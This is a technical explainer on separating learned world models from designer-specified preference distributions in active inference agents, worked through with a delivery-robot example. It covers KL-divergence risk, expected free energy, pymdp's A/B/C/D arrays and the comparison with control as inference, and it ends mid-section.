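# Separating learned world models from specified preference distributions in goal-directed AI agents

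## What are a world model and a preference distribution?

A goal-directed agent is a system, such as a robot or a planning program, that chooses actions for the results it expects from them. To do this, it needs information about what would happen after each course of action and what should happen. Many designs represent both as probabilities. The agent learns a world model, which gives probabilities for what will follow its actions. Its designers usually write the preference distribution, which gives probabilities for what the agent should bring about.

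The distinction is easiest to see in active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience and cognitive science that treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference. An active inference agent has a predicted distribution and a preferred distribution over the same future, and it favours actions that bring the predicted one closer to the preferred one. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) describe the predicted distribution as the agent's current beliefs about where a plan leads, and the preferred distribution as a fixed statement of where things should end up, whatever the plan. Other agent designs make a similar distinction using rewards, costs or images of a goal.

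### A delivery robot

For a robot that carries parcels through an office building, the *state* is whatever matters about the situation, such as which floor the robot is on, whether the parcel is still in its tray, and whether the recipient's door is open. The robot cannot access the state directly, so it has to infer it from *observations* such as camera images and barcode scans.

In active inference, a *policy* is a sequence of actions, such as calling the lift, riding to the third floor, driving to the door and handing over the parcel. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, so it helps to check which sense an author means.

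The *world model*, or generative model, holds the robot's learned probabilities for how states, actions and observations are related. Torresan and colleagues build theirs as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which actions change the state with some randomness and the agent sees only signs of the state. Its two main tables are labelled A and B in the literature. A gives the probability of each observation in each state, and B gives the probability of each next state after each action. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, add a third table, D, for the probabilities of the starting state. These tables may be badly wrong when the robot is new, but it corrects them with experience. For a table like A, this is close to counting how often each observation has occurred with each state.

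Suppose the lift has come on seven of the robot's eight calls, and somebody has answered the door on eight visits out of ten. If the two events are independent, the policy that uses the lift succeeds with probability 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. The robot's *forecast* for that policy is therefore a 0.7 probability of success and a 0.3 probability of failure. A forecast is always for a particular policy, so the same world model would produce a different forecast for a policy that takes the ramp.

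The *preference distribution*, by contrast, stays the same whichever route the robot considers. The robot's designers have set it to assign probability 0.9 to success and 0.1 to failure. Other names for it include "target distribution", "prior preferences", "goal distribution" and "the C vector". As Da Costa and colleagues note, designers may define it over states (the recipient has the parcel) or over observations (the screen shows a signature).

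The meaning of the 0.9 varies slightly between papers. Torresan and colleagues treat the spread of the distribution as strength of preference, so a "hard" goal puts nearly all the probability on one state and a "soft" goal spreads it over several. In *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, a paper on robot planning, Conkey and Hermans (2020) use the probabilities to express uncertainty about whether a given state satisfies the goal. Neither interpretation suggests that anyone wants one parcel in ten to go astray, but the arithmetic treats 0.9 as the literal target.

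### Measuring the gap

To avoid choosing goals it can't reach, the robot has to weigh what it prefers against what it can expect. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes a shortcut in which the agent draws a goal at random from the desired distribution, then infers which actions would probably have led there. This chooses the goal by desirability alone, regardless of whether the agent can reach it, so a robot built this way might keep picking a drop-off point behind a locked door.

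The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each outcome, divide the forecast probability by the preferred probability and take the logarithm. Then average the results, using the forecast probabilities as weights:

KL(forecast ‖ preference) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 ≈ 0.154 nats

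A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the same gap is about 0.222 bits. The success term is negative because success is less probable under the forecast than under the preference. The failure term outweighs it because failure is three times as probable under the forecast as under the preference. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

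Minimizing KL divergence can therefore favor a policy that is less likely to succeed. A policy with a 0.9 chance of success matches the preference distribution and has a divergence of zero, while a policy with a 0.99 chance has a divergence of about 0.071 because its forecast exceeds the preferred probability of success.

The divergence is also not symmetric. Start from the preference instead, and the weights change:

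KL(preference ‖ forecast) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 nats

The divergence from the forecast to the preference distribution is large when a policy makes an outcome likely that the designers hardly prefer. The divergence from the preference distribution to the forecast is large when a policy leaves an outcome unlikely that they do prefer. With three outcomes, the choice between these two calculations can reverse the ranking of policies, though with two it can look like a technicality. Suppose the front desk and the loading dock are equally good places to leave a parcel, and the corridor between them is a bad one. One policy heads for the desk. Another is so erratic that the parcel is equally likely to end up in any of the three places.

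| | Front desk | Loading dock | Corridor | KL from forecast to preference | KL from preference to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Desk policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Erratic policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Measuring from the forecast favours the desk policy, because it rarely leaves a parcel in the corridor, even though it serves only one of the two good places. The erratic policy does better when we measure from the preference, because it serves both good places, and the third of its parcels that land in the corridor worsen its score only slightly. Conkey and Hermans call the desk policy's behaviour mode-seeking and contrast it with trying to cover everything the goal distribution allows.

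They also give a practical reason to reverse the measure. If the designers had asked for success with probability 1, every policy with any chance of failure would be infinitely far from the preference, because the calculation divides by zero, and the robot could not rank those policies. Reversing the measure gives finite values, about 0.357 for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and 0.010 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Active inference normally measures from the forecast to the preference and calls the result *risk*, which is one component of expected free energy, the score it uses to rank policies.

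### Two ways to close a gap

The delivery robot has a gap of 0.154 nats, and there are two legitimate things to do with it.

Evidence should change the forecast. If the lift fails to come on the next two calls, its record drops to seven in ten, the forecast for the lift policy drops to 0.56, and the gap between the forecast and the target widens to about 0.386 nats. The wider gap is the right result, because the forecast has to reflect what happens in the building.

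Action should change the world to fit the preference. The robot might take the ramp and call ahead so that somebody comes to the door. If the world model gives that policy a 0.9 chance of success, the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes closes because more parcels will probably arrive.

The divergence can also be reduced illegitimately. Raising the forecast to 0.9 without any evidence brings the divergence to zero, but three parcels in ten still fail to arrive. Lowering the preference to 0.7 has the same result, but it does so by changing the robot's target instead of its forecast.

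Philosophers call this contrast *direction of fit*. The classic illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and it would be foolish to correct the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A forecast works like the detective's record and a preference distribution like the shopping list, even though the record and the list may contain the same words.

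This distinction doesn't require an agent to have thoughts in any rich sense. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* applies it to patterns of activity in sensory systems and to loss functions in reward systems, where belief-like states track what is probable and desire-like states track what is valuable. The distinction is less clear in active inference, which expresses both in terms of probability, and researchers dispute whether its preferences are themselves a kind of belief. The two roles can still be distinguished. In the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Parr and colleagues describe a good fit between model and world as descriptive to the extent that the model accounts for the agent's sensations, and prescriptive to the extent that the agent brings about the sensations it prefers.

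Decision theory has an older version of this distinction. Probability measures how likely each outcome is, utility measures how much it is worth, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* shows how to convert utilities into a preference distribution with a softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the softmax's scale factor is one, the robot's preference of 0.9 to 0.1 corresponds to a utility difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between success and failure.

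### What "separate" can mean

People may mean any of three things when they call a world model and a preference distribution separate, and an agent can have one kind of separation without the others.

*Separate storage* means that the world model and the preference distribution sit in different parameters. In the agents of Torresan and colleagues, tables A and B hold the world model and a further set of probabilities holds the preference, so an engineer can open the file and read what the agent is set up to pursue. Preferences stored separately can still be part of the same model as everything else. Da Costa and colleagues count them as part of the generative model, which doesn't require changing any of the numbers.

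*Separate learning* means that the world model and the preference distribution come from different data. The robot learns about lifts and doors from its own trips, while its preference comes from a work order. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify the preference in advance, because active inference agents cannot in general learn what they ought to do. Da Costa and colleagues describe a biological counterpart in humans, who start life preferring a body temperature around 37°C and certain ranges of oxygen and glucose. In the mathematics, these preferences have infinite precision, so experience cannot change them.

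Preferences can also be learned from data. Conkey and Hermans mention goal distributions that engineers estimate from human demonstrations. In one of their experiments, a robot has to intercept a moving target, and its goal is a distribution over the target's position that it revises as observations come in. This revision is compatible with the rule that evidence should change only the forecast, because the robot is learning a fact about the world while its instruction to meet the target stays the same. A single goal distribution can thus mix an instruction with a belief about how to carry it out, and it takes some care to determine which part a given piece of evidence should change.

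*Separate change* means that somebody can alter the world model or the preference distribution without altering the other. Everything the delivery robot knows about the lift still holds when it gets a new address, and the address still holds after the lift is repaired. Conkey and Hermans demonstrate one half of this in a task where a robot navigates among obstacles, by using different goal distributions and different measures of the gap in the same planning framework. This is the sense that matters most to an operator who wants to correct a goal without retraining the whole system.

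Designers can easily build an agent that has one of these properties but lacks another. For example, a delivery robot might have separate neural networks for forecasts and preferences, both trained on the same customer ratings. If customers at the front desk give generous ratings out of politeness, the bias can make deliveries there look both more likely to succeed and more worth making. Another robot might have one network with two outputs, and learn forecasts from trip logs and preferences from work orders. The data are separate, but the outputs share weights, so when an engineer retrains the network after the lift repair, the robot's preferences may also shift, even though the work orders haven't changed.

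## How does active inference score a policy with the two?

Active inference ranks policies by expected free energy, and lower scores are better. The score is risk, the divergence from the forecast to the preference distribution, adjusted for how much the agent would see and learn while following the policy. At every time step, the agent works out what state it is in, predicts where each policy would lead, scores the predictions and takes one action.

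### Four arrays

The world model and the preference distribution enter this cycle at different points, which is easiest to see in software. With the open-source Python library *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), a designer builds an agent by supplying four arrays of probabilities.

| Array | What one entry gives | Size | Where the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of an observation in a given state | observations × states | Inferring the state; predicting observations |
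| B | Probability of a next state, given the present state and an action | states × states × actions | Running the model forward |
| C | Preferred probability of an observation | observations | Scoring policies |
| D | Probability of a starting state | states | Making the first estimate of the state |

A robot with 12 states, 5 possible observations and 4 actions would need 60 numbers for A, 576 for B, 12 for D and 5 for C. The library has functions that update A, B and D from experience. C normally stays as the designer wrote it, so an operator who wants the robot to do something else can rewrite those five numbers and leave the other 648 unchanged. By default the same C applies at every time step, but a designer can supply a different one for each step.

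### From an observation to a forecast

Suppose the delivery robot switches on in a corridor that could be on the second or third floor. D gives each floor a probability of 0.5. The camera then reads a "3" on a wall sign. A gives that reading a probability of 0.9 on the third floor and 0.2 on the second, where the camera sometimes misreads a smudged 2. Bayes' rule multiplies each floor's starting probability by the probability of the reading on that floor, which gives 0.45 for the third floor and 0.10 for the second, then rescales the results to add up to one. The third floor now has a probability of about 0.82.

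Large models have too many states for the exact calculation, so agents approximate it by minimising *variational free energy*. Da Costa and colleagues show that it is an upper bound on surprise, the negative log probability that the world model assigned to what the agent observed. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues distinguish variational free energy, which agents use to infer states, from expected free energy, which they use to plan.

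C does not affect this step. As Heins and colleagues explain, preferences matter only when the agent selects a policy, because only future observations are still uncertain. The robot's estimate would still be 0.82 if its parcel were for someone on the second floor.

Next, the robot runs the world model forward under each policy. It applies the part of B for the first action, which turns beliefs about the present state into beliefs about the next one, and does the same for each later action. Multiplying by A turns the predicted states into predicted observations. Uncertainty about the present state carries over into the forecast. If knocking at the recipient's door works with probability 0.8 on the third floor and never on the second, and the robot believes it is on the third floor with probability 0.82, it forecasts success with probability 0.82 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

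This step takes most of the computing time. Torresan and colleagues' agents chose among four moves at each step and planned four steps ahead, so they had 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 policies to evaluate. Planning ten steps ahead would have given them more than a million. Da Costa and colleagues suggest dropping a policy as soon as its score becomes much worse than the best so far, but they doubt that this pruning is enough for long horizons.

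### Risk, ambiguity and novelty

Once it has a forecast for every policy, the agent calculates:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Of the three terms, only *risk* contains C, so changing the preferences can affect the ranking of policies only through risk.

*Ambiguity* is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The agent uses A to calculate the entropy of the observations in each state, then averages it over the states that the policy leads to. Entropy is the average negative log probability of the outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, because the camera image then depends reliably on what is in the room.

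Ambiguity can outweigh a considerable difference in the chance of success. Suppose the robot can hand over its parcel on an unlit landing, where the handover succeeds nine times in ten, or at a well-lit desk, where it succeeds seven times in ten. The camera misreports the outcome one time in five on the landing, whether the handover succeeds or fails, and never at the desk. The designers have set a preference of 0.9 for *seeing* a successful handover and 0.1 for seeing a failed one.

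The desk policy has a risk of 0.154 nats, as before, and no ambiguity. On the landing, the robot expects to see a success with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which gives a risk of 0.104. The ambiguity is the entropy of an 80/20 reading, which is 0.500. The landing therefore scores 0.604 against the desk's 0.154, so the robot chooses the desk and gives up 20 of the 90 successful deliveries it could expect per hundred attempts in exchange for a clearer view of the result. Whether that is sensible depends on what the designers wanted from the robot, but the formula sets this trade-off without their input.

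*Novelty* is the information the agent expects to gain about the parameters of its own world model. The agent subtracts novelty from a policy's score, where lower is better, so this term favors policies from which the agent expects to learn more. Torresan and colleagues use two novelty terms, one for A and one for B.

The size of the credit depends on how much experience the agent already has. Da Costa and colleagues store that experience as counts and approximate the information from one more observation as one over twice the count for that outcome, minus one over twice the total count. For an event with two outcomes, this averages one over twice the total. The lift has come on seven of the robot's eight calls, so one more call would provide about 1/16, or 0.06 nats, of information. After 80 calls, it would provide about 0.006 nats. A new robot will therefore sometimes take the lift partly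 to find out how reliable the lift is, and will do so less often as the counts grow.

In *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, Waldeck (2026) tested how much this term matters. He built two grid worlds in which only a planner that learned its world model could find the safe route. An agent that planned with the novelty terms reached the goal in every episode, while comparison planners that updated their beliefs in the same way either stopped improving or took the risky route. Removing terms one at a time suggested that novelty caused the difference.

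He also points out that designers can lose the novelty term by accident. A common simplification treats beliefs about the parameters as independent of the states and observations in an imagined future. This makes the updates easy to calculate, but no imagined observation can then change the agent's beliefs about its parameters, so novelty is zero for every policy even though the formula still contains it.

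### The same score in another form

Many papers write expected free energy without risk or ambiguity, as a combination of information gain and expected log preference. The two versions are equal, and a short derivation shows why. Let Q stand for the forecast, C for the preference distribution and H for entropy, and leave out novelty, which is the same in both versions. The score of a policy is:

G = KL[Q(o) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(o | s)]

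Here o is the future observation, s is the future state, and E is an average over the forecast. Writing out the KL divergence splits it into two parts:

G = −H(o) − E[ln C(o)] + E[H(o | s)]

The two entropy terms can then go together:

G = −(H(o) − E[H(o | s)]) − E[ln C(o)]

The bracket holds the uncertainty about the observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the state. It measures how much the state reveals about the observation. By Bayes' rule, Q(o | s) / Q(o) is the same as Q(s | o) / Q(s), so the bracket also measures how much the observation reveals about the state. This gives the second form:

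expected free energy = −(information gain about states) − (expected log preference)

The landing can serve as a check. Its observations have an entropy of 0.573, and subtracting the ambiguity of 0.500 leaves an information gain of 0.073. The expected log preference is 0.74 ln 0.9 + 0.26 ln 0.1 = −0.677. The score is the negative of their sum, −(0.073 − 0.677) = 0.604, the same as before.

Novelty rewards learning the tables of the world model, such as how often the lift comes, while information gain about states rewards learning about the current situation, such as which room the recipient is in today. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a standard test of information gain about states, a T-shaped maze in which the reward lies in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere shows which. If both arms are equally likely, seeing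 the cue is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so a detour to look at it can improve a policy's score before the agent gets any closer to the reward. They also test a noisier maze and a larger grid with a locked door, and conclude that the information terms are necessary and sufficient for this kind of behaviour.

Some older methods use only part of expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues point out that an agent is doing what engineers call KL control if it minimises only risk, and is maximising expected utility if it maximises only expected log preference. If designers remove the preferences and keep the information gain, the agent explores only to gain information.

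The derivation is exact when the designers define preferences over observations. When they define preferences over states, risk plus ambiguity is in general an upper bound on the score above, but only if the preferences over states and observations are compatible, which they may not be. Champion and colleagues add that nobody has yet rigorously justified the version with observations. The version with states has a rigorous justification, but it doesn't yield the form with information gain. So although the algebra connecting the formulas is sound, the reason for choosing this particular sum is less settled than its wide use suggests.

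### Scoring three deliveries

A simpler case isolates what risk does. The robot always sees correctly how a delivery ended, so ambiguity is zero, and it has enough experience for novelty to be negligible. The preference is 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure. The robot is choosing among three policies:

- drive to the lobby, take the lift and knock (0.7 chance of success)
- drive up the ramp and wait at the recipient's door (0.95)
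- drive to the lobby and give the parcel to the receptionist, who always accepts it (1.0)

| Policy | Forecast of success | Information gain about states | Expected log preference | Score with preference 0.9/0.1 | Score with preference 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.70 | 0.611 | −0.765 | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Ramp | 0.95 | 0.199 | −0.215 | 0.017 | 0.495 |
| Receptionist | 1.00 | 0 | −0.105 | 0.105 | 0.693 |

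With the 0.9/0.1 preference, the ramp has the best score, and certain success scores worse than a 95% chance. An agent that maximised expected log preference would choose the receptionist, because −0.105 is the highest value in that column. The active inference agent takes the ramp, because the forecast for the ramp is closer to the target of 0.9.

The same explanation applies to the information column. When observations reveal the state perfectly, the information gain about states equals the entropy of the forecast. Giving the parcel to the receptionist earns no credit because the robot already knows how it will end. The other two policies earn credit for resolving uncertainty that they created, even if the robot has no later decision in which to use what it learns. Information gain therefore rewards the robot for taking a chance on the delivery, whereas in the T-maze it leads the agent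 to look at something useful.

Now suppose an operator changes only C, to 0.5/0.5. The forecasts stay at 0.7, 0.95 and 1.0 because they come from A, B and the robot's estimate of its current state. The scores change to 0.082, 0.495 and 0.693. The lift moves from last to first as soon as the operator saves the file, even though the robot has learned nothing new about any of the three options.

In the same example, the active inference agent treats 0.5/0.5 as a target. It favours the policy whose outcome is hardest to predict and would rather fail half its deliveries than complete them all. An operator could easily read 0.5/0.5 as "no preference between success and failure". That reading would be correct for an agent that maximised expected log preference, since every policy would score −0.693. To make the robot indifferent to the outcome, the operator would have to remove the risk term, because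 every setting of C specifies a target distribution.

### From scores to an action

The agent converts its scores into probabilities for the policies with a softmax function. It takes the exponential of each negative score and divides by the total, so a policy with a lower score gets a higher probability. Before doing this, it can multiply all the scores by a *precision* parameter, usually written γ, which controls how strongly small differences in score affect the probabilities. With the original 0.9/0.1 preference, the three policies come out as follows:

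| Policy | Score | Probability at γ = 1 | Probability at γ = 10 | Probability at γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.154 | 0.313 | 0.153 | 0.001 |
| Ramp | 0.017 | 0.359 | 0.600 | 0.987 |
| Receptionist | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.247 | 0.012 |

At low precision the agent chooses almost at random, and at high precision it nearly always takes the policy with the best score. Da Costa and colleagues describe γ as the agent's confidence in its choice of policy and connect it with the activity of dopamine neurons.

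Some agents include more than expected free energy in the softmax. The agents of Torresan and colleagues keep no record of their own past actions, so they also subtract each policy's variational free energy, which is low when the policy fits the observations so far. Da Costa and colleagues mention an extra term for habits. In the version by Nuijten and colleagues, the agent also penalizes a plan by how far it would move the agent's beliefs away from what its model originally predicted. All these terms can change what the agent does while C stays the same, so knowing C is not enough to predict an agent's choice.

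The agent still has to choose a single action. It can simply follow the most probable policy. Torresan and colleagues instead add up, for each action, the probabilities of all the policies that start with it, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The agent then makes a new observation and repeats the process.

These two rules can lead to different actions. At γ = 1 the ramp is the most probable policy, but the lift and the receptionist both start with a drive to the lobby, and their probabilities add up to 0.641. A robot that adds up probabilities by first action will therefore drive to the lobby. At γ = 10 the ramp alone has a probability of 0.600, so the same robot will take the ramp. Precision can change the action of a robot that adds up probabilities this way, even though it never changes the order of the policies.

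Torresan and colleagues' agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one, and only 6 of their 256 policies got there. Some agents gave failing policies as much probability as the six that worked, or more. They still often reached the goal, because they added up the probabilities of all the policies that began with the same move, and the correct first moves had the highest total. In some episodes the wrong moves had a slightly higher total and the agents failed. An observer who saw only the actions would have had trouble telling how badly some of these agents had ranked their policies.

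### From rewards to preferences

Designers who already have a reward function can convert it in the same way as utilities, with a softmax. This makes the preferred probability of each outcome proportional to its exponentiated reward:

C(o) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The scale factor β, or inverse temperature, sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on the highest rewards. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the robot's preference of 0.9/0.1 requires a β of about 2.2, and 0.99/0.01 requires about 4.6. β changes the target distribution, while γ changes how decisively the agent acts on its scores. The two are easy to confuse because both multiply a term inside a softmax.

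Substituting this preference into the formula for risk shows what the agent does with the reward:

risk = −(β × expected reward) − (entropy of the forecast) + a constant

The constant is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If we divide the rest by β, the agent is maximising expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its forecast. The entropy term is why the ramp beat the receptionist. At a β of 2.2, one nat of entropy is worth 0.46 units of reward, and the entropy of the ramp's forecast is enough to make up for its 5% chance of failure.

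This makes the agent sensitive to the scale of its rewards, whereas doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best for an agent that maximises expected reward. For the delivery robot, doubling the rewards at the same β raises the odds of success to failure in C from 9:1 to 81:1, so C gives success a probability of about 0.988. The ramp then scores 0.033 and the receptionist 0.012, so the robot switches to the receptionist, where success is certain. Designers who borrow a reward function from another project therefore have to decide what its units mean, which they could ignore with a reward maximiser.

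Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when the two approaches agree. If the agent sees the state directly and already knows the transition probabilities, ambiguity and novelty drop out, so expected free energy equals risk. An agent that minimises it maximises reward in the limit as β goes to infinity, when C puts all its probability on the outcomes with the highest reward. At any finite β, the agent also gives some weight to the entropy of its forecast.

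Designers can get close to that limit, but they can't write the limiting values into C, because every other outcome would then have a preferred probability of zero and any policy that might lead to one would have infinite risk. Risk rises slowly as a preferred probability approaches zero. For the ramp policy, with its 5% chance of failure, a preferred failure probability of one in a thousand gives a risk of 0.148, one in a million gives 0.492, and one in a trillion gives 1.183. Each further thousandfold reduction adds about 0.345.

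Using a zero in C to forbid an outcome tends to disable the ranking of policies when the world model is learned. The tables in the scheme of Da Costa and colleagues come from counts that are always positive, so the model gives every transition some probability. Every policy could then lead to the forbidden outcome, so all of them would have infinite risk and the softmax could not rank them. The scheme avoids this problem by defining its probability distributions over outcomes as strictly positive. The exponential formula also avoids it, since no finite reward produces a probability of zero.

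If the designers give the forbidden outcome a very small preference instead of zero, the penalty is finite. At a preference of one in a trillion, a 1% chance of the outcome adds roughly 0.01 × 27.6, or 0.28 nats, to the risk, before the small correction for entropy. A policy with large enough advantages elsewhere can still be chosen despite this penalty.

Da Costa and colleagues prove in the same paper on reward maximisation that, even with a suitable β, the standard scheme can miss the highest reward when it plans more than one step ahead. This is because the agent scores fixed sequences of actions, while the best next action often depends on the outcomes of earlier ones.

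Suppose two doors lead from a hall to the recipient's office, and one of them, chosen at random, is locked each day. The robot can see which one as soon as it enters the hall. The plan "go to the hall and use the left door" succeeds half the time, and so does the same plan with the right door. Taking a service corridor instead succeeds 80% of the time. A robot that compares fixed sequences will take the corridor if its preference for success is strong enough to outweigh the information it would gain in the hall. If it went to the hall and chose the unlocked door after seeing which one it was, it would succeed every time. Replanning after each step doesn't help, because the robot never enters the hall.

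The remedy is a recursive version of active inference, *sophisticated inference*, in which the agent considers what it would do next in each situation it might reach. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version can find the reward-maximising choice over any finite number of steps. In Nuijten and colleagues' noisy maze, agents that could adapt each action to the current state similarly did better than those that committed to a fixed plan.

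## Are preferences part of the world model?

The delivery robot stores its preferences in a separate array and never uses them to estimate its location. Much of the active inference literature, however, describes preferences as prior beliefs and includes them in a single generative model that is biased towards what the agent prefers. Researchers disagree about whether this is harmless notation or a confusion about what a preference is.

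### Why call a preference a belief?

One motive is simplicity. Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to minimise variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise. An agent built on this principle infers states and learns by minimising that quantity, and its designers would like it to choose actions the same way. In the April 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues object to planners that search through policies with a hand-written algorithm, because the principle leaves no place for one. They also have engineering reasons. A planner that works by inference can give an approximate answer whenever it is stopped. Programmers also have to write only one calculation for each part of a model if planning shares its objective with the rest of the agent, instead of two if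 planning has its own.

Inference works on probabilities, so goals have to be expressed as probabilities too. "The robot prefers to see a delivered parcel" becomes "the robot expects to see a delivered parcel", and the robot avoids surprise by delivering it.

This move also answers the well-known objection that an agent that only avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which animals plainly don't do. Suppose the delivery robot can wait in a dark cupboard or in a corridor. In the cupboard, its camera returns a black image 99% of the time and a single view of the corridor the other 1%. In the corridor, it sees ten views equally often. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, its average surprise is 0.056 nats in the cupboard and 2.303 nats in the corridor, so if it only avoids surprise, it should stay in the cupboard.

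Friston, Thornton and Clark replied to the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argued that surprise depends on the model, and that an animal's model does not lead it to expect a life in the dark. The robot's designers could similarly give it a model that assigns probability 0.01 to a black image and 0.099 to each corridor view. Average surprise is then 4.58 nats in the cupboard and 2.31 in the corridor, so the robot leaves the cupboard.

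The reply works, but it changes what the probabilities mean. The cupboard still produces a black image 99 times in 100, so a robot that assigned that image a probability of 0.01 would be badly wrong about what it would see there. To predict that, it also needs the accurate probability.

### Biasing the model

The usual way to combine a world model with a preference distribution is to multiply them. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes what it calls the standard biased generative model, which multiplies the ordinary probabilities for starting states, transitions, observations and actions by "goal priors" over future states and observations, then rescales the result.

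For the policy of taking the lift, the robot forecasts success with probability 0.7 and failure with probability 0.3, and its preference distribution assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.63 and 0.03, which rescale to about 0.95 and 0.05. The biased model therefore puts the chance of success at about 0.95, although the robot's records support only 0.7.

*Control as inference*, a framework from reinforcement learning, arrives at the same 0.95 but gives it a clearer meaning. It leaves the world model unchanged and adds a yes-or-no *optimality variable* for each time step. The probability of a "yes" is the exponential of the reward for the state and action at that step, so rewards must be zero or less for this to be a valid probability. If success earns 0 and failure earns −2.2, success counts as optimal with probability 1 and failure with probability about 1/9. The agent assumes the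 answer was "yes" and uses Bayes' rule to infer which states and actions would have led to it.

For the lift, success contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and failure contributes 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.033, so success accounts for 0.95 of the total. This is the probability of success given that the behaviour was optimal. Without that condition, the probability is still 0.7, and the robot can still retrieve that value.

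*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) concludes that active inference loses a degree of freedom by putting value into the model. A joint distribution over states and observations implies exactly one overall distribution over observations. If designers set that distribution to what the agent prefers, the same model cannot also represent what the agent should predict.

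A variant of active inference makes the comparison exact by putting the bias toward preferred outcomes in the probabilities of observations given states (table A). When those biased probabilities are set equal to the optimality probabilities, the variant has the same objective as control as inference for an agent that sees the state directly. The part of the variant's model that should describe the agent's sensors then describes value, whereas control as inference represents the two separately.

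The frameworks also lead to different choices. Millidge and colleagues fix the inferred states to the transition model's predictions, so that the agent can influence them only through its actions. Without this restriction, the agent tends to take excessive risks, because it plans as if it could change how the world works to avoid a bad outcome. With it, the robot again scores the lift with a 0.7 chance of success. If the robot always sees how a delivery ended, a fixed plan's score is its expected reward, which is −0.66 for the lift, −0.11 for the ramp and 0 for the receptionist. Control as inference therefore picks the receptionist, whereas the active inference agent took the ramp.

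The two frameworks also lead to different kinds of exploration. Control as inference, which separates preferences from the world model more cleanly, rewards an agent for varying its actions, so the agent explores at random. Active inference rewards expected information, so the agent seeks out useful observations.

Millidge and colleagues don't say which framework is better. They associate control as inference with the mainstream view in machine learning that perception should recover the world accurately and control should choose the actions. Active inference fits better with embodied theories of cognition, in which perception and action form a continuous loop and biased perception can be useful. Their criticism applies most directly to the biased model as written on paper. An agent built with *pymdp*, where A and C are separate, still has an accurate description of what its sensors do.

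### Forecast and target

Champion and colleagues trace part of the confusion to notation. Preferences over observations are usually written P(o;C), but some papers drop the C and write P(o). P(o) is also a common way to write the *marginal likelihood*, P(o|m), the probability that a world model m gives to an observation, averaged over states. They quote a 2019 paper in which Parr and Friston treat the two as the same and compare the agent to a crooked scientist who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes.

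A robot that reads a wall sign to tell which of two floors it is on needs separate probabilities for what it expects to read and what it prefers to read. Before it looks, the marginal likelihood of reading "3" is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, summed over the two floors. Designers who want the robot on the third floor might set the preferred probability of that reading to 0.85. If the two numbers had to match, the robot would either overestimate how often it will read "3" or take 0.55 as its goal.

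Champion and colleagues also prove that two harmless-looking assumptions together erase the distinction. The first is that preferences don't affect which observations each state produces, since wanting to be on the third floor doesn't sharpen the camera. The second is that preferences don't affect what the agent infers from an observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent gives to a state after an observation is P(o|s) × P(s) / P(o). With preferences included, the first assumption leaves P(o|s) as it was, and the result is P(o|s) × P(s|C) / P(o|C). The second assumption makes these two results equal. If every state could have produced the observation, P(o|s) cancels:

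P(s) = [P(o) / P(o|C)] × P(s|C)

The fraction in brackets is the same for every state, and both distributions over states sum to one, so the fraction must equal one. The agent's prior beliefs about states are then identical to its preferences about them. A robot that wants to be on the third floor would have to believe just as strongly that it is already there. Champion and colleagues find both assumptions in the 2019 derivation, but report that more recent work, including the 2022 textbook by Parr and colleagues, no longer makes the second one.

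One formulation takes preferences out of the generative model and defines two distributions over the future, a *forecast* that comes from the world model and a *target* that holds the preferences. Keeping them apart also helps avoid errors in derivations, because Bayes' rule relates the parts of a single distribution, and published derivations often apply it to terms from two different ones. The information gain depends on the forecast alone, so an agent can have both the curiosity of active inference and the unbiased predictions of control as inference.

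### Preferences that no state can satisfy

The separation is not complete. To derive the different forms of expected free energy from one another, Champion and colleagues have to give the target the same table A as the forecast. The agent then wants whatever observations its preferred states would naturally produce, and preferences over states determine preferences over observations:

preferred observations = A × preferred states

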